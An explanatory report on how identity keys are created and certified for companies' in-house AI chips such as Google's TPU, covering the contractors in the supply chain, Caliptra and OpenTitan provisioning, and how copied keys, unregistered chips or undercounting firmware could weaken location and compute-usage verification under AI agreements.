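# Who puts the identity keys into a developer's own AI chips

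## Who builds an in-house AI chip and why it needs an identity key

An in-house AI chip is a processor that a company designs for its own data centres instead of buying one from a chipmaker such as Nvidia. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each have a line of them. These companies, called developers here, design the chips but rely on contractors to fabricate, package and test them. During that work, each chip receives an identity key based on a secret number that no other chip should have. The chip can later use the key to sign reports about its identity, its firmware (low-level software) and, in some proposals, its location and how its owner uses it.

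Regulators, and governments that have AI treaties with each other, also have an interest in such reports. They cannot inspect every rack in every data centre, and signed reports could replace part of that inspection. How much they could replace depends on who created the key and who vouches for it.

### The companies that make a TPU

Google's chip is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, which Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) calls the most mature programme among the big cloud companies. (An ASIC is a chip built for one kind of work.)

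Google first designs a TPU's architecture, which is the choice of computing units and the data paths between them. A design partner then turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can print. Broadcom, an American chip company, has done this for seven generations since 2014. According to Business Today's *How Google is quietly planning to take on Nvidia*, Google keeps control of the core architecture while Broadcom handles the rest of the chip work, including power management and advanced packaging. In an April 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs, and another to supply networking and other components for Google's racks up to 2031.

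Besides laying out the chip, Broadcom "arranges manufacturing for TPUs", according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (November 2026). MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, helped design the input and output modules of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, Jacobs writes in *MediaTek is shifting from smartphone chips toward a billion-dollar bet*. Jacobs adds that both companies have reportedly raised their wafer orders with the factory. If that is right, the design partners place the orders, and Google may have no direct contract for those wafers. Any plan that relies on the developer to control what happens on the production line has to allow for the possibility that another firm has booked the line.

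The factory, or foundry, is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Ironwood on one of its 3-nanometre processes. It prints many copies of the circuit on a silicon wafer. A contractor then packages the chip by joining the separate pieces of silicon with stacks of memory into one component. TSMC has its own packaging technique, CoWoS, which Google uses heavily. Google also sends packaging and testing work to ASE, a Taiwanese contractor, and has recently added large orders there, according to UDN's *日月光先進封裝業務報捷 三喜臨門營運迎來爆發期*. Firms like ASE are called test contractors, or OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). A chip typically gets its keys on a test floor.

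Last, someone mounts the packaged chips on boards and the boards in racks. Google designs its own motherboards. It is harder to establish who assembles the machines, because The Straits Times names several of Google's chip suppliers but no server assembler, and Broadcom's filing covers only components.

More companies are also joining the TPU supply chain. In 2026 Google signed a deal with Marvell, a Broadcom rival, that includes some TPU work. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, puts Intel's packaging order in 2028 and attributes it to TSMC's CoWoS lines being full through 2027. Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners*, relays reports that Google plans to have Samsung make wafers too. These are press reports, and some of the plans may fall through. If they go ahead, TPUs will come from two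 foundries and at least three packaging firms, and whoever runs the identity scheme will have to run it at all of them.

People outside the chain also don't know how many chips pass along it. Jacobs gives Google's target for 2028 as 7 million TPUs, while UDN, writing later, cites market estimates of 12 to 15 million for the same year. Some of that gap is probably due to growth in Google's plans, but a verifier still couldn't use figures like these to tell whether a list of chips was complete.

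The other developers use many of the same contractors, as Tom's Hardware describes:

- Amazon's Trainium comes from Annapurna Labs, a design house that Amazon bought in 2015, with Marvell as partner and TSMC as foundry.
- Microsoft has also worked with Marvell on its Maia chips, and TSMC makes the current Maia 200.
- Meta is a Broadcom customer for custom chips, and TSMC makes its MTIA line.

### How a chip proves which chip it is

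Google wants chips with an identity so that it can detect counterfeit parts and genuine parts on which someone has installed altered firmware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes Caliptra, an open-source security block inside processors "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". Caliptra gives the processor a unique identity, takes short fingerprints, called measurements, of the firmware and settings in use, and signs them with a key that the hardware protects. These checks matter because a device may give an audit false information about its origin, its software or even what kind of device it is, as Richardson (2025) points out in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, a draft for internet engineers.

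Signing uses a pair of linked keys. The private key, which stays secret, makes signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures but cannot, in practice, use it to make new ones. Suppose a chip uses a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, with the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key and 7 as its private key.

1. The verifier, the outside party that wants to check the chip, picks a random number below 33, say 4, and sends it to the chip. This is the challenge.
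2. The chip raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. It sends back 16 as its signature.
3. The verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. That is the number it sent, so the signature is good.

With numbers this small, an impostor could find the private key, 7, in a minute by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. A real RSA key is hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to factor a number that size in a useful time with today's computers. The challenge has to be random because an eavesdropper could otherwise record one answer and keep replaying it without the chip. In a real exchange, the chip signs the challenge together with its measurements. This signed report, called an attestation, shows the verifier the current state of the firmware.

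So far the verifier has learned only that some device holds the number 7. That device could as easily be a laptop as a TPU. To find out more, the verifier needs a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given type. The party whose key signs the certificate is called the issuer, or certificate authority. The verifier checks the certificate the same way it checked the chip's answer, but with the issuer's public key, which it must already have obtained by a route it trusts. Richardson likewise divides a manufacturer-installed identity into a private key, which must stay under the strict control of a trusted part of the device, and a certificate, which anyone may see, privacy concerns aside.

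Each certificate covers one chip. A verifier who wants to know how many chips a company has, or whether it has heard from all of them, also needs a register, which lists every genuine chip and its public key. The register is useful only if each chip has its own key, which isn't guaranteed. Richardson notes that many smartphones share one key across a large batch to protect their owners' privacy, so the key identifies the model but not the individual phone. If a thousand AI chips shared a key this way, they could all identify themselves as the same chip.

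Two failures of such a system matter most to an outsider. The first is a false identity, where the issuer certifies a key that does not sit inside the chip it supposedly belongs to, because somebody kept a copy or because the key was only ever a file on a server. The second is an unregistered chip, which works but is missing from the register, so nobody sends it a challenge. A verifier who does the arithmetic above correctly will notice neither, because the result is the same for a false identity as for a true one, and an unregistered chip is never checked.

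### When the maker is also the operator

In the ordinary case, a merchant chipmaker such as Nvidia issues the chips' identities and sells the chips to a cloud company, which runs the machines. The chipmaker has records of what it shipped and the cloud company has records of what arrived, and neither can edit the other's. If the cloud company wanted false identities to show an inspector, it would have to extract keys from finished chips or persuade the chipmaker to certify fakes, which would risk the chipmaker's reputation with all its other customers. The check is imperfect, because a chipmaker wants sales and may not look hard at a good customer, but this kind of fraud normally requires either both firms to take part or one to successfully attack the other's hardware.

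A developer that makes its own chip may be able to deceive a regulator without another company's help. It designs the chip, decides how the chip gets its identity, can issue the certificates itself and operates the chip in its own building. It could hide ten thousand chips by leaving them off the register. It could also try to certify keys held in software and use them to answer the challenges, so that its chips appeared to be running an approved workload while they did something else. Contractors would know some of the facts, such as how many wafers they had processed, but they have no particular reason to tell anyone.

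None of this implies that Google or any other developer has done such a thing, but security built for a developer's own purposes may not meet a verifier's needs. Google's Titanium document lists the threats that the architecture addresses: a rogue insider with physical access to the machines, a rogue insider with access to the software, and an external attacker who breaks in over the network. Google's confidential-computing features are also meant to keep customers' data from its own administrators. The list doesn't include the company as a whole acting on a decision from the top. Google has no reason to include that threat, but a treaty partner would put it first.

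The distinction between in-house and merchant chips has become less clear, however. According to The Decoder, customers could use TPUs only through Google Cloud until the spring of 2026, when Google announced that it would ship them to selected customers' data centres. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* quotes Alphabet's finance chief as saying on an earnings call that deliveries began in the second quarter. She expected only a small part of the revenue from these agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027.

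Google now has several ways to place TPUs outside its own buildings. It sells complete systems for installation at the customer's site, and IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* names Anthropic as one buyer. Anthropic will also get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, subject to conditions. (The industry measures large installations by the electricity they draw.) Oracle's cloud will offer TPUs from 2027. Meta already uses TPUs to serve AI models in production, in its own data centers according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, Haranas (2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, says it has more than 100 significant TPU customers,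 a figure that includes those who rent as well as those who buy.

Crux AI, a joint venture of Google and the investment firm Blackstone, plans to offer 500 megawatts of TPU capacity in 2027. Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026) reports that Meta is close to leasing about 375 of those megawatts, with nothing signed as of early December. Crux is formally a separate operator, but Google supplies its chips, software and services, and a long-serving Google executive runs it, so a verifier might hesitate to count it as an independent observer.

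Bloomberg Intelligence expects TPU sales outside Google Cloud, including related hardware and software, to grow from about $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028, according to The Straits Times. These sales bring back something like the merchant check, because Meta or Anthropic can count the chips it receives and would object if half its machines had no valid certificate. Some buyers will care about the identity for their own sake. Google is aiming a new version, the TPU 8tx, at governments and regulated firms that want hardware protection for their data, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026). But Google would presumably still issue the identities of the chips it sells. Customers also see only their own machines and cannot tell a regulator what is in Google's data centers, so the problem remains for the chips Google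 keeps.

A verifier has to decide whom to trust to confirm that a key belongs to a real chip. It could trust the developer, which designed the chip and has the strongest commercial reason to keep forgeries out of its fleet. It could trust the foundry or test contractor, which handles every chip before the developer receives it and doesn't operate any of them. Or it could require an independent authority to supervise provisioning, in which the keys are created and certified during manufacture, and to sign the certificates itself.

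## How an identity key is created and certified on the test floor

A chip gets its identity key during testing, which has two rounds. The first, wafer test, takes place while the copies of the circuit are still joined together on the wafer, and the equipment reaches each one by pressing fine needles onto its contacts. The second, final test, is also done by automatic equipment, after the wafer has been cut into single chips, called dies, and these have been packaged. A tester needs access to nearly everything inside the circuit to find faults, but a chip that holds a secret should allow almost none, so provisioning has to close off that access. Whoever controls the equipment during this process has opportunities to copy or forge an identity that no longer exist once it is finished.

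The *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how to create and certify an identity key for Caliptra, the security block that Google describes as part of its processors. The guide is published by CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that maintains Caliptra's design. Companies don't have to follow it to use the Caliptra name. According to version 2.0 of the full specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025), Google and Microsoft have committed to putting Caliptra in the cloud chips they design themselves, but the specification excludes the test contractor's work. The guide therefore shows how a TPU could get its key, though Google may do parts of it differently.

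### From a locked die to a certified chip

Two parts of Caliptra control the procedure. One is a bank of fuses, memory cells that equipment can switch from 0 to 1 once but not back. The station can lock each section of the bank, and after that nobody can change it, except to wipe certain sections when the chip is retired. The other is the lifecycle controller, a circuit that keeps the chip in one of a fixed set of states and opens or closes its test connections to match. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a set of slides by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues at Google and Microsoft, explains that the controller records its state in the fuses as a 48-byte counter that can only go up.

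The provisioning station, the equipment on the test floor that runs the procedure, takes each chip through these steps:

1. The die comes off the production line in the raw state, with every fuse at zero. Only the connection to the lifecycle controller works.
2. The station sends an unlock token, a kind of password, and the die moves to its first test state. The correct value of this token is part of the circuit itself, because the fuses are still blank.
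3. Wafer test begins. The station can now reach Caliptra's processors and the scan circuits, which let test engineers read and set the chip's internal state.
4. The station writes eleven more tokens into the fuses, 16 bytes each, for later moves between states. Then it finishes wafer test.
5. One of those tokens moves the die to the manufacturing state. The scan circuits close, and so do the direct connections to Caliptra's processors.
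6. A 64-byte secret seed goes into the fuses, along with fingerprints of the public keys that will decide which firmware the chip accepts.
7. The station asks the chip for a certificate signing request. Caliptra derives its identity key from the seed and sends out a message containing the public half, some identifying details and an authentication code.
8. The station passes the request to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds the issuer's signing key and uses it without revealing it. The HSM checks the authentication code and, if it is right, signs the certificate.
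9. The station can save the certificate in the chip's ordinary memory. It then uses another token to move the chip to the production state, in which only the lifecycle controller's connection still works.

CHIPS Alliance describes these steps as if they all took place at final test, but each company can choose where to do which part.

The HSM signs two certificates because the chip has two identity keys. One key uses elliptic-curve signatures, which are common today, and the issuer's signature on its certificate takes 96 bytes. The other uses ML-DSA-87, a newer scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the signature on its certificate takes 4,627 bytes. The signatures aren't secret, so they can go into ordinary storage in the chip or onto a server the chip can reach. Each time it starts, Caliptra can rebuild the rest of each certificate from 96 bytes of identifying details in its fuses.

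The private key itself is not in the fuses. The chip recomputes it from the seed every time it starts from cold. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a description of the block's permanent boot code, gives the calculation for the elliptic-curve key, which in outline is:

- device secret = unscramble(seed)
- root = KDF(device secret, "idevid_cdi")
- key seed = KDF(root, "idevid_ecc_key")
- identity key pair = KeyGen(key seed)

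KDF stands for key derivation function, a way of mixing values that is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. The words in quotation marks are fixed labels. A different label in the third line produces the seed for the ML-DSA key. Caliptra erases the device secret as soon as it has computed the root, and firmware never has access to the private key.

This calculation always produces the same private key from the same seed, so the chip can safely lose the key when the power goes off. But anyone who has a copy of the seed and can unscramble it can compute the private key on any computer. The key that unscrambles the seed is part of the circuit. CHIPS Alliance calls it a class key, which suggests that every chip of a given type has the same one. Anyone with the design files could presumably find it, including the developer, its design partner and the foundry.

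After manufacture, Caliptra uses the identity key mainly to certify a second key, which certifies a third, and so on down to the key that signs attestations. A verifier follows these certificates from the attestation back to the issuer. If the identity key is false, everything below it is false too, but all the signatures will still be valid.

### What the authentication code and the one-way states prevent

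The authentication code in step 7 makes it harder for someone on the test floor to substitute their own request. The first version of Caliptra lacked this protection. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that an attacker between the chip and the HSM could have submitted a request for the attacker's own key and passed it off as Caliptra's. The issuer would then have certified a false identity.

The code is an HMAC, a short tag that the chip computes from the message and a secret key. Unlike a signature, an HMAC is checked with the same key that made it, so the HSM recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and compares the two. A match shows only that the request came from somebody who had the shared key. If the developer chose that key, it can produce a valid request on a laptop. A verifier can't repeat the check later because it doesn't have the key, and it wouldn't want to rely on the result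 if the developer supplied the key. It therefore has to trust someone else's account of what the HSM received.

The one-way states guard against a different danger: someone bringing a finished chip back to the test bench. If a chip could return from production to manufacturing, its owner might write in a new seed, request another certificate and have one chip with two identities. If it could return to a test state, the owner could try to read the secret through the scan circuits. The fuses can't go back to zero, so the chip can't return to either state, and the lock on the seed's section stops anyone from overwriting the seed.

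A company can reopen debugging on a production chip by signing a random challenge from the chip. There are up to eight levels of access, each with its own key. A faulty chip can go into a return state, which opens all its test connections, and it doesn't go back into service afterwards. The chip includes its debug state in one of the certificates it issues, so a verifier who reads the whole certificate chain can tell when someone has opened the chip for debugging. Anyone can move a chip from any other state to the scrap state without a token, which wipes the secrets in its fuses.

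These measures limit what people can extract from a chip or change inside it, but they don't protect against a copy of the seed that someone made before the seed went into the chip.

### How a die travels from wafer test to final test

Between wafer test and final test, a die may move from one company to another. A TPU that TSMC makes and ASE packages has to travel between their factories, and a thief could steal dies that have already passed wafer test. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, uses a set of tokens to protect dies in transit. Caliptra's engineers based their lifecycle controller on OpenTitan's, so the two work in much the same way.

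At wafer test, the station unlocks the raw die with a token and runs its tests. It also burns in a device identifier, a unique 256-bit number. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* suggests that the chipmaker encode the wafer's lot number and the die's position on the wafer in this identifier. The station then writes two more tokens into the die, one for reopening the test state and one for leaving it, and locks the die. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a locked die behaves just like a raw one, and anyone who has it can only present a token or scrap it.

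The tokens have to reach the second site by another route. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes an optional arrangement in which a server at the first site collects the identifiers and tokens, encrypts them and sends them to a cloud service. At final test, the station reads the die's identifier and requests the matching tokens from a local server called the provisioning appliance. The die unlocks, finishes its tests and moves to the production state before it receives its keys.

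Dies stolen in transit therefore won't run. They also contain no identity key, because the hardware blocks storage of the root secrets while a die is in a raw, locked or test state. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains that the controller accepts a token only after someone has written and locked the section of fuses that holds it, so nobody can get through by entering a row of zeros if an operator leaves the tokens blank.

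The protection is weaker against insiders. The token that opens a raw die is the same for every device, so one leak exposes them all. The chipmaker can choose whether the transport tokens differ from die to die, and if they don't, one leak exposes every die that shares them. Either way, the transport tokens reach the die unencrypted at wafer test, so whoever runs the station could write them down and pass them to a thief. Comparing the identifiers from wafer test with those from final test could reveal missing dies, but only to someone who has both lists and can rely on them.

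OpenTitan explicitly doesn't trust either contractor to keep the device secrets or the certificate-signing keys confidential. Only the chip and the provisioning appliance, with its HSM, are supposed to have them on the factory floor. But the project assumes that the foundry and the test contractor won't work together to defeat the appliance's check that a chip is genuine. It doesn't publish the details of that check, though collusion might matter because OpenTitan derives a chip's identity partly from a value in its fuses and partly from a secret in its circuit. A foundry can study the circuit, and a test contractor handles the chip when the fuse values go in. If one company does both jobs, as TSMC may for some of the chips it packages itself, the assumption has no obvious basis.

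OpenTitan also covers failed chips that are returned to the chipmaker. Full debugging of a returned chip requires a token unique to that chip. The hardware uses the chip's current state to compute its keys, so a chip in the return state computes different keys than it did before. The chipmaker therefore can't use a return as a pretext to impersonate the chip's owner.

### Who could learn the device secret

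A device secret can come from a random-number generator on the chip, from physical variation in the silicon, or from outside the chip. The source determines who could have kept a copy.

Since Caliptra version 2, released in July 2025, the chip has been able to generate the seed itself. The station sets a bit to request one. The boot code checks that the chip is in the manufacturing state, reads 64 bytes from the chip's own noise source and sends them straight to the fuses. The station gets back only a report of success or failure. If the circuit works as designed, no person or machine outside the chip sees the seed. An OpenTitan chip can also generate its own secrets. OpenTitan's final-test code, *ft_personalize.c*, has the chip compute its key pair, fill in a certificate except for the issuer's signature and send it out for signing.

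The weak point is the randomness. As Richardson notes, a device may have no random-number generator that anyone can verify, and attackers have broken keys made this way. In RSA, the scheme in the toy example above, suppose one chip picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes 33. Another chip, with a poor generator, also picks 3, along with 13, and publishes 39. Anyone who compares 33 and 39 can find the common factor 3 and use it to work out both private keys. Finding a common factor is quick even when the numbers are hundreds of digits long and nobody could factor either one alone. Caliptra's keys work differently, but if its generator could produce only a million different seeds, an attacker could try them all.

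Caliptra tests its noise source for faults. For example, by default it treats the same bit 41 times in a row as a failure. These tests should catch a broken generator, but they wouldn't catch one that somebody had rigged to produce a random-looking sequence they could predict. Only the developer, its design partner or the foundry would have much opportunity to rig the generator, and an outsider would need to examine the chips to detect it.

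A chip's secret can also come from physical variation. No two transistors come out exactly alike, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns these differences into a number that is stable for one chip and varies unpredictably between chips. CHIPS Alliance allows the device secret to come from a PUF instead of from fuses. Nobody chooses the number, and a factory can't give two chips the same one on purpose. But if the chip has a test mode that outputs the number, whoever runs the station can record it. Some manufacturers even want the number to leave the chip. In one method that Richardson describes, the silicon supplier passes each chip's secret, which may come from a PUF, to the company that builds the finished device. That company computes the same key pair as the chip, certifies the public half and is supposed to destroy the private half. Both companies have then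 had the secret, and a courier may have too, since Richardson says batches of secrets are often sent by courier.

The third possibility is injection, in which an HSM or another machine outside the chip generates the secret and the station loads it. In the first version of Caliptra, the seed always came from outside the block, by whatever method the chipmaker chose. An outside generator is easier to check, and the issuer can sign the certificates in advance. When the chip generates its own key, the production line may have to wait for the issuer's answer. But as Richardson points out, injection exposes the key to the factory's equipment, which makes the factory a more attractive target. Using each secret immediately and never storing it leaves less opportunity to steal it, but a verifier a year later has no way to check that nobody stored it.

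Encryption keeps an injected secret from some of these people. In OpenTitan's version, the chip first makes a temporary key pair, and the appliance encrypts the secrets so that only this chip can decrypt them. The test equipment passes them from the appliance to the chip only in encrypted form. But the appliance generated the secrets, so anyone who controls its software or can read its memory could have kept a copy. CHIPS Alliance also warns companies to consider whether the equipment that loads the seeds could put the same seed into several chips, which would then share one identity.

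On-chip generation looks clearly best for a verifier who worries about copies, because it gives the fewest people a chance to make one. But it is hard to confirm that a given chip generated its own seed. The calculation from seed to certificate is the same for all three origins, and the resulting public key looks the same too.

### Randomness added after delivery

An owner who doubts the factory can protect itself to some extent. Caliptra has 32 bytes of fuses for field entropy, which is randomness that the owner adds after the chip arrives. They come as four slots of 8 bytes. (One passage of the specification has two slots of 16, which adds up to the same.) The chip mixes the contents of all the slots into a second key, the owner-level key. Leaving out a label, the calculation is:

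- owner-level root = HMAC(root, field entropy)

The chip then derives a key pair from this root, as it did for the identity key. Someone at the factory who kept the chip's seed could still compute the identity key, but couldn't compute the owner-level key from the seed alone, because that key also depends on a number that didn't exist when the chip left the factory. The owner records the new public key and from then on accepts only reports that trace back to it.

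How much this helps depends on the number of slots the owner fills. Somebody with the seed can guess the field entropy and check each guess against the owner-level public key. With one slot there are 2^64 possibilities, about 18 billion billion. A machine that tried a billion a second would need up to 585 years, but ten thousand such machines would need up to about three weeks. With all four slots there are 2^256 possibilities, too many for any conceivable number of machines to try.

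Using an owner-level key is optional, and CHIPS Alliance also attaches several conditions to it. The riskiest moment is when the owner first records the new key, because only the identity key certifies it at that point. A thief who can use the identity key and has access to the network could get a forged owner-level key onto the owner's list, so the owner has to confirm by some other means that it is talking to the chip in front of it. Afterwards, the owner should refuse any other owner-level key certified by the identity key, unless the chip goes through the whole process again. If the chip later goes back to the manufacturer for repair, someone there may be able to read the fuses, including the field entropy. The owner also has to keep its own list of valid owner-level certificates, because no standard service exists for revoking them.

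It also matters who supplies the extra randomness. OpenTitan has a similar value, the owner seed, which is added when a chip gets a new owner. But one table in OpenTitan's key specification lists the chipmaker as the provider of that seed, in which case the new owner would still be relying on the chipmaker.

Field entropy doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the owner. A developer that operates its own chips and has kept their seeds can choose the field entropy when a chip arrives and keep a copy. It can then compute the identity key and the owner-level key on an ordinary server, which can answer challenges as if it were the chip. Every certificate in the chain will be valid. Even a developer that never had the seeds decides which owner-level keys go on its list, and it can change a chip's owner-level key by filling another slot. An inspector could have their own random number written into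 the fuses, but the developer can copy the number if it passes through the developer's equipment on its way to the chip.

### Five separate powers

A verifier therefore needs to know who knows the device secret, who runs the station, who signs certificates, who keeps the register and who signs firmware. Asking only who injects the key is too narrow, because if the chip generates its own secret, nobody injects one, and fraud is still possible elsewhere.

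The same company can hold all five powers, or they can be split among several. In OpenTitan's scheme, the test equipment, the appliance that signs the certificates and the online register are separate systems, which need not have the same operator. Trippel and colleagues describe three ways to divide the work for Caliptra, ranging from an owner that runs everything to a vendor that delivers finished chips. Splitting up the powers helps a verifier only if the holders are independent of each other. For example, if a contractor's station is connected to a developer's HSM and the developer also has the key for authenticating requests, the developer can still get a certificate for a key that never passed through the station.

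Richardson distinguishes three ways certificate signing can fail even when the issuer is honest. If the issuer's private key leaks, an attacker can impersonate any chip and invent new ones. If the issuer loses the key without a leak, existing certificates stay valid but it can't sign new ones. If someone tricks the issuer into signing a certificate it shouldn't have, the damage is serious, but the issuer doesn't have to start over because the key is still secret.

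The register is complete only if people follow the procedure. In OpenTitan's scheme, the appliance sends a chip's certificate to the register at the end of a successful run, so a chip that never completes the run doesn't appear. The chipmaker can later send the register a list of certificates to reject. In Caliptra's sequence, a token moves a chip into the production state. Under the guide's procedure, the certificate is signed before that, but the token works whether or not a certificate exists, so a chip can leave the factory in working order without one. Whoever runs the station and has the tokens could produce unregistered chips without forging anything.

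The last power, signing firmware, belongs to whoever holds the firmware-signing key, and it affects what a genuine chip will report about itself.

| Power | What a dishonest holder could do | What the holder couldn't do with this power alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the device secret | Answer challenges from a server in place of the real chip, given the secrets in the circuit design | Get a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist |
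| Running the station | Copy injected secrets that aren't encrypted, load one secret into several chips, or let chips leave without a certificate | Sign a certificate, or get one for a request that the HSM rejects |
| Signing certificates | Certify a key that is only a file on a server | Learn the secret inside a real chip |
| Keeping the register | Leave working chips off the list, or remove genuine ones | Make a valid certificate for a new key |
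| Signing firmware | Make a genuine chip give false reports about what it is doing | Certify an identity for a chip that doesn't exist |

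## What a signed location or usage report depends on

A signature shows only that some device holds the key. To learn where a chip is or how much work it has done, a verifier also needs a measurement. For location, the verifier can use its own equipment to time the chip's response. For usage, it has to rely on the chip's own count of its work, kept under firmware that the developer usually writes. A well-made identity key therefore improves the reliability of a location report more than that of a usage report.

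### How a response time limits distance

No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 km a second, so a quick answer can't have come from far away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a location check in which a chip answers a series of servers around the world. With one server, the verifier runs the usual exchange of challenge and signature from a place it knows, and uses its own clock to time how long the answer takes to arrive after it sends the challenge.

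The signal has to travel there and back, so:

- distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the distance limit at light speed is 300,000 km a second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2, or 1,500 km. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. Most long-distance traffic goes by fibre, but a radio link through the air runs at nearly full light speed, so a verifier that expects determined cheating should use the 1,500 km limit.

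The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip takes time to sign. Correcting for the signing time is risky. If the chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign, a verifier might subtract that time and conclude that the chip is within 800 km by fibre. But someone with a copy of the key and a machine that signs in 0.1 milliseconds could be up to 990 km away and still answer in time.

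The random challenge normally prevents replays, and here it also prevents early answers. Anyone who could predict the challenge could sign it in advance, send the answer early, and seem closer than they are.

More servers give a more precise location. If two servers 1,500 km apart each get an answer over fibre in 10 milliseconds, the answering device is within 1,000 km of both. That leaves a lens-shaped area about 500 km wide and 1,300 km long. A nearby server helps even more, since an answer over fibre in 2 milliseconds puts the device within 200 km of it.

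An owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a fast answer confirms that the device is near the server. A late answer doesn't confirm that the device is far away, because it might come from a smuggled chip or from a busy network. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the method would give a general, country-level location. He expects it to separate chips that smugglers very probably haven't touched from chips that need a closer look.

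So far "the device" has meant whatever signed the challenge, which may not be the chip. Suppose first that the key exists only inside a chip 5,000 km from the server. The owner could put a computer next to the server to intercept the challenge, but that computer can't sign it. It has to forward the challenge to the chip and wait at least 33 milliseconds for the answer, even at the speed of light. Intercepting the challenge therefore doesn't make the chip appear closer, and the limit applies to the chip itself.

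Suppose a developer kept the seeds of 10,000 chips and can compute their keys. It declares that the chips are in Oregon but ships them somewhere else. An ordinary server can make thousands of signatures a second, so a single machine in Oregon could answer a daily challenge for every one of the missing chips. The answers would arrive on time with valid signatures, but they would show only where the server is.

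Scher and Thiergart call protecting the chip's private key the main security issue in this kind of location check, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. They discuss extraction as a form of tampering with the chip, but a key copied on the test floor works just as well and can be obtained without breaking into a chip.

Malicious firmware does less damage here because it can't shorten the signal's travel time. But in a chain of certificates like Caliptra's, firmware that controls one link might get the chip to certify a key on a server elsewhere. That server could then answer in the chip's place.

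### Why a usage report also needs honest firmware

A usage report gives the amount of work a chip has done over some period. The simplest unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. A more detailed report would give the number of arithmetic operations. A circuit in the chip counts the work, firmware reads the count and adds it to a running total, and the chip signs the total together with the verifier's challenge. The verifier then adds up the totals from every chip on the register.

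*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of computing among the things that hardware could report without exposing a company's secrets. That figure is useful partly because some rules depend on it. The paper cites an American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, that required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations.

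Scher and Thiergart call the method for checking a limit of this kind compute accounting. The data centre keeps a record of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of the record as it can, and the operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Here is an example with round numbers:

- A chip performs 10^15 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 27.8 million chip-hours.
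- The register lists 50,000 chips. In 30 days they have 36 million chip-hours between them.
- The verifier confirms that 35 million of those went on permitted work. The remaining 1 million are far too few for a run of 10^26 operations.

This conclusion depends on the register being complete. If the developer has another 40,000 unregistered chips, those chips add 28.8 million chip-hours in the same 30 days, which is enough for the run. The verifier would see the same sum, because unregistered chips send no reports.

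A usage report also depends on the firmware counting all the work a chip does. Even if the register is complete and every key exists only inside its own chip, the firmware could leave some work out of the total. The 50,000 chips have 438 million chip-hours in a year, so firmware that left out a little over 6% of them could conceal a run of 10^26 operations. Each chip would sign the wrong total with its genuine key, so the signatures would still pass verification.

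Someone cheating on a location check usually wants a chip to seem closer than it is, and the speed of light prevents that. But no physical law stops a chip from signing a usage report that understates how busy it was. The verifier could look for outside evidence such as electricity use, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell from power consumption what kind of work a chip is doing, at least when a government is trying to hide it.

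Whoever holds the firmware-signing key controls what the counting firmware does. The chip's signature check keeps out thieves and hackers, but not the holder of that key. A developer normally writes the firmware for its own chips, so it is likely to hold the key too. Even if an independent authority supervised every step on the test floor, the developer could send out an update a month later that undercounts usage, unless other parties also had to approve each version.

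The firmware measurements in each attestation give the verifier some protection, but a fingerprint identifies a firmware version without showing what it does. To rely on the fingerprint, the verifier has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the firmware with that fingerprint, then repeat this for each update. A verifier that simply accepts the developer's list of approved fingerprints is trusting the developer to count honestly. Even a careful verifier can miss an attack that changes the firmware after the chip has started, because the measurement describes what the chip loaded at startup.

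A chip designer could build the whole counter from fixed circuits that firmware can't alter, but an identity key can't show that a design has no hidden functions.

Scher and Thiergart discuss two ways to rely less on the chip's own count. In one, the verifier reruns some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compares the results. They call such a data centre "a tall order". The other is a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, which puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, and an enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. A FlexHEG may be a better way to check usage than relying on the AI chip's own report, but the extra processor would need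 its own identity key and firmware, and someone would have to provision it.

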